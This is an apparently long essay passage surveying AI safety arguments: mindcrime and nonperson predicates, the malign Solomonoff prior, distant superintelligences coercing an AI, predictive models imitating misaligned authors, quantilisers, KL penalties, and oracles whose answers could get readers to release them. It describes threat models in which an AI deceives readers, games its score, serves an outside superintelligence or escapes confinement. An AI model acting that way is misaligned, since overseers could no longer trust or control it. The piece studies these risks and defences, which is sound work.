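Yudkowsky, in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), had already described a version in which the AI only tries to predict what people will do. He compared this to astronomy, where modelling simplified planets from moment to moment made predictions accurate enough for astronomers to infer Neptune's existence from unexplained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. An AI that tried to predict people equally well might end up modelling a simplified person in the same way. If asked who it was and whether it was conscious, an accurate model of Yudkowsky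 would reply that it was Yudkowsky and seemed to have experiences, for much the same reasons as he would.

Yudkowsky thinks a model like this may be detailed enough to be a person, though not necessarily the same person. If so, an AI might test trillions of hypotheses about the people around it, and each could be a person who dies when the AI rules it out.

*Mindcrime*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, points out that an AI could create more models of people than there are people alive, since it may consider many possibilities for each person. Even a task as small as working out what the instructions on a toaster oven mean involves modelling whoever wrote them. The AI might also model alien civilisations, or future versions of itself that would be conscious. An internal component, such as the one that allocates memory, might work best as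 a small self-aware agent. The article considers this last case possibly less terrible, because such components might feel neither pleasure nor pain.

The argument assumes that a computation can be a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter for their own sake. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue can therefore reject it. Yudkowsky refers doubters to his earlier essay about "zombies", hypothetical creatures that behave exactly like people but have no experiences.

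One can also doubt that a useful model would come close to a perfect simulation, even if a perfect simulation would be conscious. An efficient model might store only the probability that someone is angry, without representing a particular angry person. Yudkowsky replies that this would be very convenient, but that nobody knows it to be true, because an "abstract" quantity is still a working part of the computation. According to Arbital, a very advanced AI would probably avoid brute-force simulation, but a model with some parts abstracted away might still contain enough of a person to matter.

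One reader of Yudkowsky's post worried that novelists already do this, since they imagine characters in detail and then make them suffer for the plot. The usual answer is that an imagined character is far too sketchy to be a person. That seems right, but then the threshold for personhood lies somewhere between a character in a novel and a complete simulation of a brain, and nobody knows where. Another reader suggested that personhood comes in degrees instead. On that view, a trillion models could matter a great deal even if each one mattered only a little.

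### A test that may be wrong in only one direction

Yudkowsky proposes a safeguard called a "nonperson predicate", a test that an AI would apply to a computation before running it. The test returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know", and the AI would run only the computations that get the first result.

| What the computation really is | Test answers "definitely not a person" | Test answers "don't know" |
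|---|---|---|
| A person | The AI creates a person, which must never happen | The AI does not run it |
| Not a person | The AI runs it safely | The AI loses a harmless and perhaps useful model |

Wrongly clearing a model that is a person is worse than refusing a harmless one, because running it creates somebody who may suffer and whom the AI will probably delete. Refusing a harmless model makes the AI somewhat slower or less accurate, and it can usually try another. Even a tiny rate of wrongly cleared models would be unacceptable, because the AI may apply the test so many times. If the AI tested a trillion models that were people and the test wrongly cleared one in a million, the AI would create a million people.

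In principle, a test like this is easier to devise than a full theory of consciousness, because it only has to recognise some of the things that are not conscious. Yudkowsky suspected that in practice nobody can clear up half of the confusion about consciousness without clearing up the rest. An AI could also use several tests and run any model that at least one of them cleared. That would let it use more harmless models, but every test would have to avoid clearing a person by mistake, since one such error would be enough for the AI to run that model.

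A test that always answers "don't know" is safe but useless. Yudkowsky's *Nonperson predicate* (2015) gives the example of a test that clears only rocks. A useful test has to clear enough computations to build a capable AI, including some fairly good ways of predicting people. In 2008, Yudkowsky admitted that he had no nontrivial test.

Approving whole classes of computation does not solve the problem. Even a model of gravity could in theory contain a person, because a large enough system of stars and planets could act as a computer that runs one. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but a search for accurate models of people might bring it about. If the test blocks the most accurate model, the search moves on to the next most accurate, which is quite likely to be a person in some form that the test does not recognise. Armstrong's objection to adding more checks on possible futures applies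 here too. A commenter on Arbital added that the test itself must not create people. For instance, a test that ran a program and asked it whether it felt conscious would already have created any person it detected.

### Could the AI work out the answer itself?

Leaving the problem to the AI could mean asking it to predict what people would say about consciousness if they had a thousand years to think about it. Arbital considers this question unusually likely to cause mindcrime, because the obvious way to answer it is to simulate people thinking. Christiano's proposal for defining an AI's goal by long reflection raises the same concern.

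In the comments on the page, Christiano argued that the AI could behave decently long before it had a complete answer. An AI whose goal was to do whatever an idealised Yudkowsky would approve of would quickly realise that he would dislike being simulated in full. It could avoid doubtful cases or ask a human about them, as long as this was not too burdensome. An AI that could overpower humanity but not reason this well would be a catastrophe for other reasons.

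Yudkowsky answered that an AI could have recordings of him talking about the subject at length and still be confused about what he meant or how to apply it to computer programs. He thought getting reliable answers would be nearly as hard as building a friendly AI. He also thought that trying to get them by training on examples might easily involve simulating trillions of versions of him.

Christiano's answer seems good enough for blatant cases, such as an exact copy of a living person. It is less convincing for partly abstract models, because people don't know what they think about those and so can't answer when the AI asks.

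Arbital also lists some fallback options. The AI could store the people it computes instead of deleting them, and try to make sure they are happy. Or its makers could tolerate some mindcrime early on, on the grounds that it is small compared with everything that might happen later. Yudkowsky had addressed this second argument in 2008, allowing that the future might outweigh the evil of killing a few trillion people, but saying that anyone who would balk at killing a million people with a nuclear weapon should balk at this too.

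### Agents who shape the predictions

A model of a person could also do harm through its intelligence. Christiano's best-known argument of this kind concerns the Solomonoff prior (also called the universal prior), an idealised method of predicting any sequence of data. It gives every possible computer program a weight of 2^-n, where n is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. To predict the digit after 0101, it compares the total weight of the programs that print 01010 with the total for those that print 01011. If the first total is three times the second, the next digit has a 75% probability of being 0. No real computer can carry this out, but researchers often use it as a model of perfect reasoning from evidence.

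Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. The predictor ignores how long a program takes to run. Only length counts.
2. Some very short programs compute entire universes. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, takes only a few bytes in some programming languages. A universe like this might eventually produce intelligent agents.
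3. To make predictions, such a program must also read a string of digits from its universe, for example by checking one particular cell at regular intervals.
4. Agents who understood their own physics could work out that their universe was simple enough to carry weight in somebody's predictor. They could also guess which cells the program was likely to read, and take control of them.
5. They could then simulate other universes, find one where somebody is using the predictor to make an important decision, and set the cells to match that person's data. Their program would keep its weight because its predictions kept coming true.
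6. When the decision arrived, they would set the cells to whatever prediction suited them.

Humans could in principle do the same. Xu describes a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could move iron to and from the Moon to influence the predictions of anyone using this method, but the effect would be negligible because the program is long and so has very little weight.

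An honest program, which simply describes our universe, may outweigh a program with scheming agents in it by less than one would expect. The honest program also has to specify where in the universe the data come from, such as one person's keyboard, and that may take many bits. The agents' program can omit this information because the agents work it out.

Xu estimates that describing a universe with agents in it would take between 10 and 1,000 bytes, while describing the circumstances of an important decision made with this predictor would take at least a million bytes. The agents can also ignore most universes and decisions. If they care about only one universe in a million to a billion, and one decision in a thousand, they can give those cases a billion to a trillion times more weight, which is equivalent to shortening the program by about 30 to 40 bits. Xu acknowledges that these numbers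 are guesses.

In this case a false prediction does damage only when somebody uses it, so strictly speaking the harm comes after someone sees the result. But looking at the prediction would not help much, because the hypothesis behind it would have been right every time until then.

### Does the argument work?

Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly and then cheats need not be longer than one which only predicts correctly, because the agents themselves decide to cheat and nobody has to write the cheating into the program. Xu also thinks that agents with different aims might not cancel each other out, because one simple universe might have most of the influence over any particular decision, or the agents in a hundred equally influential universes might each decide to act only 1% of the time.

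In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist raises a more basic difficulty. No program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so agents inside a program can't compute it either, or simulate anyone else who uses it. It is therefore unclear what it means for them to search for universes where people use it. According to a reply to the post, agents can often understand a method well enough to manipulate it without running it, because different ways of solving the same problem vary enormously in efficiency. This is plausible for practical approximations of the prior, but then someone has to show that the malign prior argument still applies to those approximations.

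Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, explains why he came to take the argument more seriously after being sceptical of it. He had assumed that we should trust an ideal reasoner's beliefs, so if it thought that it was probably in a simulation, we should think so too. He changed his mind because the Solomonoff prior does not take into account that it is running on a computer inside the universe it is trying to predict. Under the prior, its data might just as well come from a cloud of dust or the inside of a star as from a robot's camera on an inhabited planet. Data from such a camera are therefore unexpected, and a universe whose inhabitants take an interest in decision-makers would explain them.

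Wyeth still doubts that the attack would succeed. The other universe has to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly quickly, have a great deal of computing power, and contain agents who care very much about influencing universes they can never visit. Ideally, the predictor's own universe should be simple too. The predictor also gives the attackers less weight each time they could have interfered at an important moment and did not. Wyeth compares the argument to a proof of God that runs "I think, therefore God exists". He guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, and he isn't sure whether the question is purely academic.

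Readers of his post discussed whether a practical version would have the same problem. One suggested limiting both the length and the running time of the programs, which makes the calculation possible and still guarantees that the predictor's total error will be small. Another replied that the time limit would usually exclude programs that simulate our own universe, because they need too much computing. The predictor would then rely on whatever efficient program its search found, which might itself be a reasoner with goals. A small total error would not rule out one false prediction at the worst possible moment. A reader of *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* asked why a similar remedy, a penalty on slow programs, wouldn't work if the hostile reasoner had to do so much simulating.

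In the post *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi claims that the argument depends little on the Solomonoff prior. If he is right, fixing the prior's flaw would not be enough to solve the problem.

### Thinking about distant superintelligences

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes an attack that works because the AI knows it is a physical system, so the attack does not depend on the blind spot.

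Suppose an AI's goal is to do what its programmers want, and it identifies the programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence could simulate a million copies of this AI and give each one the same keystrokes. The AI can't tell whether it is the original or a copy, so it concludes that it is almost certainly a copy and that the superintelligence causes its keystrokes. It then serves the superintelligence instead of the people at the keyboard.

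The damage comes from the AI's own beliefs about what a distant superintelligence would do. No signal has to pass between them, and an AI that never considered the matter would be safe from this attack. According to Arbital, the attack needs three conditions. First, the AI must reason about what causes its own observations. Second, it must expect distant superintelligences to care about what happens here and to take into account how AIs like itself reason when they choose their actions. Third, changing the AI's beliefs about its surroundings must be enough to change what it tries to do.

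Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* lists four dangers of an AI modelling alien superintelligences. One is that an AI that models a hostile superintelligence in detail is in effect running it, and it might find a way to take over. Another is that the AI might give in to blackmail if it concludes that the modelled superintelligence would otherwise do something terrible. A third is that modelling an alien civilisation could be mindcrime. The article recommends designing the first advanced AIs so that they don't think about aliens.

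Christiano found the worry about simulating a hostile superintelligence unpersuasive. He wrote in the comments that it would matter only if speculating about aliens were a much better way to develop a powerful AI than existing methods, and if AI development went that slowly, there would be worse problems. An AI with so much computing power would also presumably consider which thoughts were safe for it to have. Its safety would then depend on judging its own weaknesses accurately, a problem its designers would have to solve anyway. He also thought safety researchers should hold strange-sounding concerns to a higher standard of proof, because otherwise nobody would listen when one was real.

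Yudkowsky replied that he was thinking of an AI designed to use only a fraction of its great ability. A hostile mind inside it could be smaller than the AI and still be dangerous, because it would not hold back. This is a fair answer to the first objection, since somebody might build such an AI on purpose, but it is a weaker answer to the second. Yudkowsky agreed that he would not raise this concern first with people who already had trouble taking the subject seriously.

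Christiano suggested treating an AI's being fooled about where it is as an ordinary failure to learn. A sensible AI should stop predicting that it is in a simulation after being wrong a hundred times. Yudkowsky pointed out that the distant superintelligence might really be running the million copies, which would take little of its computing power. The AI's belief would then be reasonable, and a safeguard that removed only false beliefs would not remove it.

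### Asking for a text from the future

Existing AI systems don't weigh every possible program, but language models do learn by predicting text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) considers what could go wrong if people used a powerful predictor by describing a situation and asking what text would come from it, such as a research paper from twenty years in the future. The model may predict that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with people's, would have written the paper. An accurate prediction would then reproduce whatever that AI would write, including any attempt to deceive the reader.

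Asking for a better paper can make this more likely. Suppose the model assigns a 10% probability to a future in which misaligned AIs write the research, and 90% to one in which people still write it.

| Paper requested | Chance that people would produce it | Chance that misaligned AIs would produce it | Chance that the author is a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Brilliant | 0.01% | 1% | 92% |

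The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them much. If AI authors have a larger advantage at brilliant work than at competent work, requiring brilliance makes it more likely that the author is an AI. Selecting for a very high score similarly changes what kind of candidate is likely to qualify.

This concern is much less far-fetched than hostile agents in the Game of Life. The model must be a fairly pure predictor, and good enough at predicting a cunning author to write something cunning, but it does not need to have goals of its own or contain a whole universe. Chatbots receive further training after learning to predict text, so it is unclear how much of the argument applies to them. A user can reduce the risk by asking for work that people could plausibly have done, or by describing a situation in which advanced AI does not exist, if the model treats that description as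 true.

### Forbidding a topic of thought

If modelling people and other minds is dangerous, perhaps an AI should not do it. Arbital calls an AI with this restriction a "behaviourist genie". A genie is an AI that carries out commands, and behaviourists were psychologists who studied what people did without discussing what went on in their heads. The AI could learn freely about materials and machines, but could model minds only in simple ways that its designers had approved.

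A working version would reduce several dangers. The AI would not create people by predicting them, would know too little psychology to manipulate its programmers, and would not simulate hostile superintelligences. Arbital describes this as one of the few restrictions that might make an AI safer while leaving it able to do something important.

But the restriction is hard to enforce. Designers would need a clearly safe class of human models and a reliable way to notice whenever the AI began to model a person. This could happen while it was modelling anything that people had affected, which on Earth includes most things. A model of traffic, for instance, is partly a model of drivers. The AI would also have to keep the restriction if it redesigned itself, and a full version of the restriction would need a nonperson predicate that could screen all of the AI's hypotheses and internal components.

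The alternative is an AI that cannot improve itself, uses only methods that its designers understand, and gets human approval for each new topic. This would take a lot of vigilance. If the AI requested approval for a new way of modelling people every second, its supervisors could not check every request.

Forbidding an AI to think about aliens would be easier than forbidding it to think about people, because nobody has seen any aliens and the AI could model the rest of the world without them. But a good reasoner would naturally consider aliens when asking why we have not seen any. Christiano thought it fairly futile to try to keep a sophisticated AI from considering scenarios that humans can already imagine.

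He also had two doubts about the behaviourist genie. He would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, unless the world was very well coordinated and every other reasonable approach had failed. And he did not think the restriction made the problem much easier. If an AI is safe only until it starts to think about people, that suggests a deep fault in its design, which will probably cause trouble in some other way.

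The first doubt looks stronger now than when he wrote it, because companies have built their most capable systems by training them to predict human writing. The second is more debatable, because a restriction can be worth having as one precaution among several, even if an AI that relied on it alone would be badly designed.

The restriction would also prevent the AI from doing much of what people would want from a search through possible futures. A behaviourist genie could predict whether a library's roof would hold, but not whether children would enjoy using it. The restriction would not entirely prevent designs that exploit the panel's weaknesses either, because a program that knows nothing about people can still generate many drawings, show them to the panel, and keep varying whichever ones get high marks.

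## Does a weaker or smaller search avoid the danger?

Armstrong blamed over-optimisation for siren and marketing worlds, and thought a search could avoid them by considering fewer futures or settling for less than the best one. Unlike an extra check, a smaller search can work without a way to recognise bad futures, as long as they are rare.

We can calculate how rare they must be. Suppose one possible future in a billion (10^9) is acceptable, meaning that it is good and an inspector would think so. One in a trillion (10^12) is a siren or marketing world, which always scores higher than any acceptable future. The rest are bad and look bad. Nobody knows the real proportions, but invented ones are enough to compare the proposals. Siren and marketing worlds behave the same way in this example, so "siren" refers to both.

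### How many futures should it consider?

A best-of-n search of random futures selects a siren whenever one is among the n draws. If a kind of future has frequency p, the chance that all n draws miss it is (1 − p)^n, or very nearly e^(−np).

| Futures searched | Draw includes an acceptable future | A siren wins | An acceptable future wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 9.5% | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 10^9 | 63% | 0.1% | 63% |
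| 10^10 | 99.995% | 1% | 99% |
| 10^11 | Almost certain | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 10^12 | Almost certain | 63% | 37% |

A search of ten billion futures almost certainly finds an acceptable one and has about a 1% chance of picking a siren. In a search a hundred times larger, that chance rises to 63%. The best size is about 7 billion futures, which gives a 99.2% chance of a good result.

One commenter objected that a smaller draw contains the same proportion of sirens on average. This is true, but Armstrong replied that the draw must contain no sirens at all, since one is enough to win. In his example, one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren, and he suggested searching 10^101 or 10^102 worlds. He could be wrong about the right size by many powers of ten and still be fairly safe. The margin is smaller when acceptable futures are only a thousand times as common as sirens. Any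 size from 2.5 billion to 100 billion then gives at least a 90% chance of success, but whoever picks the size doesn't know either frequency. She could count how often a future looks good to her, but her count would include the sirens.

### Taking the first future that looks good

A commenter, Lumifer, suggested looking at futures one at a time and taking the first that seems acceptable. Armstrong agreed this was better than his own version. There are a thousand acceptable futures for every siren, so the first one to pass is a siren with probability 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The risk is the same whether the full list contains ten billion futures or ten trillion, because the search stops, on average, after about a billion. A siren's higher score doesn't make it more likely to be chosen, because the search doesn't compare futures with each other.

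Picking at random from all the futures that pass carries the same risk. Both rules are forms of "satisficing", or accepting something good enough instead of looking for the best.

Lumifer's rule requires the futures to arrive in random order. If a program sorts them so that the most promising come first, the first to pass will be the top scorer, and the rule is no safer than taking the maximum.

The pass mark also has to be modest. Armstrong imagined accepting any world that people would call "pretty cool" or "really great". If the inspectors raise their standards until only one in a thousand acceptable futures passes, every siren still passes, so the chance of getting one rises from 0.1% to 50%. If only one acceptable future in a million passes, the chance rises to 99.9%. Kwa and colleagues note that their model of a strong search, which picks at random above a high threshold, could also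 describe a satisficer. Their results about heavy-tailed errors therefore apply to a satisficer with very high standards.

### If bad futures are the common ones

If the two frequencies are swapped, so that one future in a billion is a siren and one in a trillion is acceptable, Lumifer's rule picks a siren 99.9% of the time. Best-of-n does no better, because a search large enough to find an acceptable future will almost certainly find a siren first. Even at the best search size, about a billion futures, the chance of ending up with an acceptable one is only 0.04%, so the sensible choice would be not to search.

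Both rules therefore depend on an assumption about frequencies that neither gives a way to test. Sirens may be rare because they have to meet very particular conditions, but a good future does too. If botched futures are common, the swapped frequencies may be closer to the truth.

### Twenty-five decisions

Armstrong also proposed replacing random futures with the results of real choices. Suppose people face 25 yes-or-no decisions that could affect the future of humanity, such as which AIs to switch on, which shares to buy or which charities to support. These decisions have 2^25 combinations, about 33.5 million, and people pick the one whose future they like best.

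At the original frequencies, a random draw of this size would include a siren only about once in 30,000 attempts. But it would include an acceptable future only about 3% of the time, so the proposal works only if the 25 decisions lead to much better futures than a random draw does. Armstrong expected them to, because people would choose decisions they believed to be important. Another reader added that plausible futures already reflect human values to some extent, because people act to bring about what they want.

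An inspector who spent one minute on each of the 33.5 million futures would need 64 years of continuous work. If one in a thousand were acceptable, though, she could use Lumifer's rule and expect to finish after examining about a thousand futures, which would take 17 hours. Combining the two ideas seems better than using either alone.

Armstrong called it "absolutely crucial" that none of the AIs on the list is itself optimising for approval. If one is, it is switched on in half the combinations, so nearly 17 million of the futures may be marketing worlds. This is hard to rule out because people may not know what an AI is optimising for. An ordinary-looking decision could also lead to such an AI years later, as buying shares did in the story about the paperclip maximiser.

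### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise compromise in a 2016 paper. She called it a "quantiliser", and it works as follows:

1. Start with an ordinary distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it.
2. Rank the actions by score.
3. Keep the top fraction q of the distribution, measured by probability, and discard the rest.
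4. Pick at random from what is left, keeping the relative probabilities of the actions the same.

With q = 1, this imitates the ordinary distribution, and as q approaches zero, it gets closer to choosing the best action available. With q = 0.1, the town would choose at random from the top tenth of the library designs that competent architects would normally produce.

Taylor proved a limit on the harm this can do. Write D(a) for the ordinary probability of an action a, Q(a) for its probability under the quantiliser, and h(a) for the harm it does, which is never negative. The quantiliser squeezes all the probability into a fraction q of the distribution, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, and Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying by the harm and adding up over all actions gives:

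expected harm = Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a)

The sum on the right is the expected harm of the ordinary distribution. A quantiliser that picks from the top tenth therefore has at most 10 times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour, and one that picks from the top hundredth has at most 100 times. If one ordinary library design in a thousand would fall down, the town's risk with q = 0.1 is at most one in a hundred. This bound holds even if no one knows which designs are unsound or has thought of that danger.

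MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, adds that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better. This is because a rule that may multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q gets the highest average score by multiplying the probabilities of the best actions by 1/q and dropping the other actions, as a quantiliser does.

A familiar objection to satisficing is that a satisficer might build a maximiser, because a maximiser would be very good at getting an acceptable result. According to MIRI, Taylor's quantiliser can avoid this if handing the job to a maximiser is rare enough in the ordinary distribution.

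### A quantiliser for possible futures

With the original frequencies and q = 10^-9, a quantiliser can make a siren at most a billion times as likely as it is in a random draw. The risk reaches that limit here because every siren falls within the top billionth, so it rises from one in a trillion to one in a thousand (0.1%), the same as for Lumifer's rule. The risk would be 1% if q were 10^-10, and 100% if q were 10^-12.

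But Taylor's guarantee covers all harm, and nearly every random future is dreadful, so a limit of a billion times the average harm of a random future rules out nothing. The quantiliser does well in this example only because we assumed that nobody would mistake an ordinary bad future for a good one. Taylor's theorem is more useful when the ordinary distribution is already fairly safe and needs only a little improvement.

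If sirens always score highest, a quantilizer could avoid them by also discarding the very top of the distribution. This is the subject of *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, a post listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page. In our example, discarding the top 10^-11 of futures and choosing from the rest of the top billionth would remove every siren and only about 1% of the acceptable futures. But this would require knowing that the bad futures were all at the very top and roughly how many there were. Taylor's theorem makes no assumption about where the harm lies. Real futures would probably also include many that were only partly optimised for approval, and these would score just below the cut.

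### What counts as ordinary?

MIRI acknowledges that a quantiliser's safety depends strongly on the choice of ordinary distribution. Human behaviour is the obvious choice, but its past results don't reliably show how much harm it does. Suppose that, of every 1,000 plans people would normally follow, one secretly saves 1,000 lives, one secretly kills 1,000 people, and the others have no hidden effect. On average the hidden effects cancel out, so ordinary behaviour looks harmless. If the harmful plan is among the ten with the highest scores and the helpful one is not, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks the harmful plan one time in ten, causing 100 deaths on average.

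Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when this problem removes the guarantee. He treats performance as the score plus a hidden part that the score leaves out, and assumes that the hidden part is not too bad on average when people act normally. His conclusions depend on how large it can be:

- If hidden benefits are limited but hidden harms are not, a quantiliser gives the best guarantee of any strategy.
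- If both could be unlimited, the only strategy with a guarantee is to imitate people without trying to improve on them.
- If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, either imitating people or taking the highest score gives a better guarantee than a quantiliser.

Carey's results favour imitation when a plan could have enormous hidden effects in both directions. That is presumably true of a plan that affects the whole future, but probably not of a plan for a library.

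A language model is a convenient substitute for human behaviour because it can produce any number of human-sounding plans. Jermyn (2022) points out in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that the substitution loses the formal guarantee about how bad an action can be compared with what people normally do. The top plans may also resemble the work of very capable agents, including misaligned or deceptive ones. The same problem arises when someone asks a predictor for a brilliant research paper.

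### Using it every day

The guarantee is also weaker when a quantiliser makes many decisions in a row. A trader who sells heavily on one day in ten, choosing each day independently, has a one in a billion chance of doing so nine days running. If heavy selling always gets the highest score, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 that makes a fresh choice each morning is certain to sell heavily on all nine days. The nine mild choices together have the same effect as a single choice with q = 10^-9.

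This matters a great deal if the market can absorb one or two such days but crashes after nine. If each day's selling does separate harm, the total harm is still at most 10 times the ordinary total. The trader's firm could instead apply the quantiliser once to whole nine-day plans, which would keep the chance of this run of sales below one in a hundred million. But a plan from the top tenth of ordinary plans may be only slightly better than a typical one, so the firm would give up most of the benefit.

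*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends quantilisers to sequences of decisions in which each choice affects the next situation. Kosoy shows that computing the right policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. Her approach generalises a version for repeated games that assumes independent harms, so it may not help with a harm that appears only after a particular sequence of choices.

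### When only a rare action will do

A quantiliser also can't make a good action more than 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is. If one in a trillion ordinary research plans would lead to a cure for some disease, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a one in ten billion chance of choosing such a plan. To choose one reliably, it would need a q of about one in a trillion, which would raise the limit on harm to a trillion times the ordinary level.

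A quantiliser suits jobs that people already do fairly well and want done somewhat better. It is much less suited to finding a future that nobody would otherwise have thought of, unless ordinary behaviour leads to disaster even more rarely than it produces such an idea.

### Three small experiments

Carey also tested quantilisers on three computer games, giving each program a score that only partly reflected the real aim. In the first, a car in a valley was meant to reach a finish line, but the program was scored on how far right the car was. In the second, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forwards, but the program was scored on leaning forwards. The third was a pinball game in which the program could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which did not count as proper play.

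Programs that simply maximised the score exploited the fault in all three games, and the quantilisers did better. Compared with plain imitation of all the human attempts, a quantiliser that imitated only the top hundredth did much better at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse at driving and pinball. Pinball was the only game in which the theory gave quantilisers a guarantee.

The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilisation outperformed the alternatives on these tasks is too strong. The programs learned from between 380 and 3,835 examples of play, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes. The result supports the modest conclusion that imitating people's better attempts is often safer than maximising a faulty score.

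### Selecting among a model's answers

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee to a quantiliser. It can return an answer only if that answer appears among the n drafts, which happens with probability at most n times the model's usual probability of producing it. Choosing the best of 12 replies from a chatbot therefore makes any particular kind of harmful reply at most 12 times as likely. This limit holds however badly the evaluator judges the replies, as long as it has no influence over the drafts.

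The limit also explains the risk of about 1% in the search of ten billion futures, since ten billion times one in a trillion is one in a hundred. A company could make its selection safer by using a smaller n or by picking at random from the best few drafts.

The drawback is that choosing from the top 1/1,024 of a model's answers takes about a thousand drafts per answer. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this is a lot of computation for a small amount of optimisation, so companies would probably get more from a bigger model trained for longer. Training could in principle teach a model to behave like a quantiliser without drafting so many answers, but how to do this is an open problem, according to a contributor to a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes quantilisers as more of a theoretical tool than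 a practical design.

### Penalties for moving away from a reference model

Companies that train language models on approval commonly use a different brake. They start with a reference model and subtract a penalty from the score as the new model's behaviour moves away from it. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/R(x))

Here P(x) and R(x) are the probabilities that the new model and the reference model give to an answer x. The ratio shows how much more likely the answer has become, and the formula averages the logarithm of that ratio over the new model's answers. The result is measured in nats.

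A KL penalty is much weaker protection against rare disasters than a quantiliser, because it limits only an average, while a quantiliser limits the ratio for every answer. In our example, a quantiliser with q = 10^-10 picks a siren 1% of the time, and its divergence from the random draw is about 23 nats. A process that draws at random 99% of the time and deliberately picks a siren the other 1% is just as likely to pick one, but its divergence is only 0.22 nats. A limit of one nat would therefore rule out the quantiliser and allow the other process.

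Kwa and colleagues prove that this loophole can make the penalty useless when the errors in the score have a heavy tail. Suppose the reference model has a one in a trillion chance of giving an answer that the evaluator overrates by a million points. A new model could give such an answer once in 10,000 times and otherwise behave exactly like the reference. Its average score would rise by 100 points and its divergence from the reference would be less than 0.002 nats, but 9,999 of every 10,000 answers would be no better than before. With a heavy enough tail, the average score can rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero.

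Such a model is more useless than dangerous if the overrated answers are merely poor, but it is dangerous if even one in 10,000 could be a disaster. Training might not find this loophole, and the three researchers think the score and the divergence would more likely both keep growing. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of value, relaxing the penalty is as harmless as raising the score threshold.

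The reward model they attacked looked safe by this standard. Using the most overrated string they found in 1% of answers would incur a penalty of about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02, so the penalty would easily discourage it. One could also cap the score so that no error can be enormous. They warn that a cap causes mistakes when the real stakes are enormous, since a trading program's capped rewards would score a large loss the same as a ruinous one.

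### A reference model that asks for help

A penalty is only as good as its reference model. Ideally the reference would be a trusted person, but in practice it is a model trained to imitate people from limited evidence. Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that such an imitator may not have seen enough to rule out things the person would never do, and so may give them a fair probability.

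For example, suppose three theories about a trusted architect fit everything she has designed so far but differ slightly in what they predict she would use for the frame of a library.

| Material | Theory A | Theory B | Theory C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% | 60% |
| Timber | 30% | 35% | 34% | 33% | 30% |
| Glass | 0% | 5% | 1% | 2% | 0% |

An ordinary imitator that gives the theories equal weight averages their predictions. Theory A is correct and the architect would never use glass, but the imitator gives glass a 2% chance. The penalty for a program that always chose glass would therefore be only about 4 nats, whereas it would be infinite if the program were compared with the architect herself. If glass looked splendid in the drawings, the score might easily outweigh 4 nats.

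Cohen and colleagues favour a pessimistic imitator, which uses the lowest probability that any plausible theory gives. Glass then gets zero. The remaining probabilities add up to only 90%, so the imitator asks a human for help the other 10% of the time. If it counts enough theories as plausible, the penalty is at least as strict as one based on the trusted person. They summarise the change as going from "don't do anything you know I would never do" to "Don't do anything I might never do".

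However, the program may have to keep requesting help from a person. If the plausible theories disagree completely, every action gets a probability of zero, and the penalty rules them all out. This should become rare in familiar work, such as designing another library, as the imitator sees more examples. There are no such examples for choosing between distant futures, so the program would probably need a person's help with almost everything, and she would have to judge futures that she had no experience of either.

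## Can limits on the output keep a harmful candidate from having an effect?

A weaker search is less likely to find a harmful candidate, but also less likely to find an excellent one. Some researchers would instead let the machine search as hard as it can and restrict its output. This can't prevent harm to minds inside the computation, which happens before there is any output, but it might protect the examiner and anyone affected by her decision.

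Most of these proposals concern oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. Their answers may still affect whoever reads them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would get its readers to release it, and release earns it the highest possible reward. An oracle free to give any answer would give that one. They propose two designs that should be safe even in this case, provided that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers.

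### Choosing from a short list

A low-bandwidth oracle can only pick an answer from a list that people have checked in advance. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

An answer of b bits can be any one of 2^b messages, so each extra bit doubles the number that people have to check. One examiner working without breaks, at a minute per message, would need 2^b minutes to check them all.

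| Bits in the answer | Possible messages | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 32 | 32 minutes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 20 | About 1 million | 2 years |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 2,000 years |

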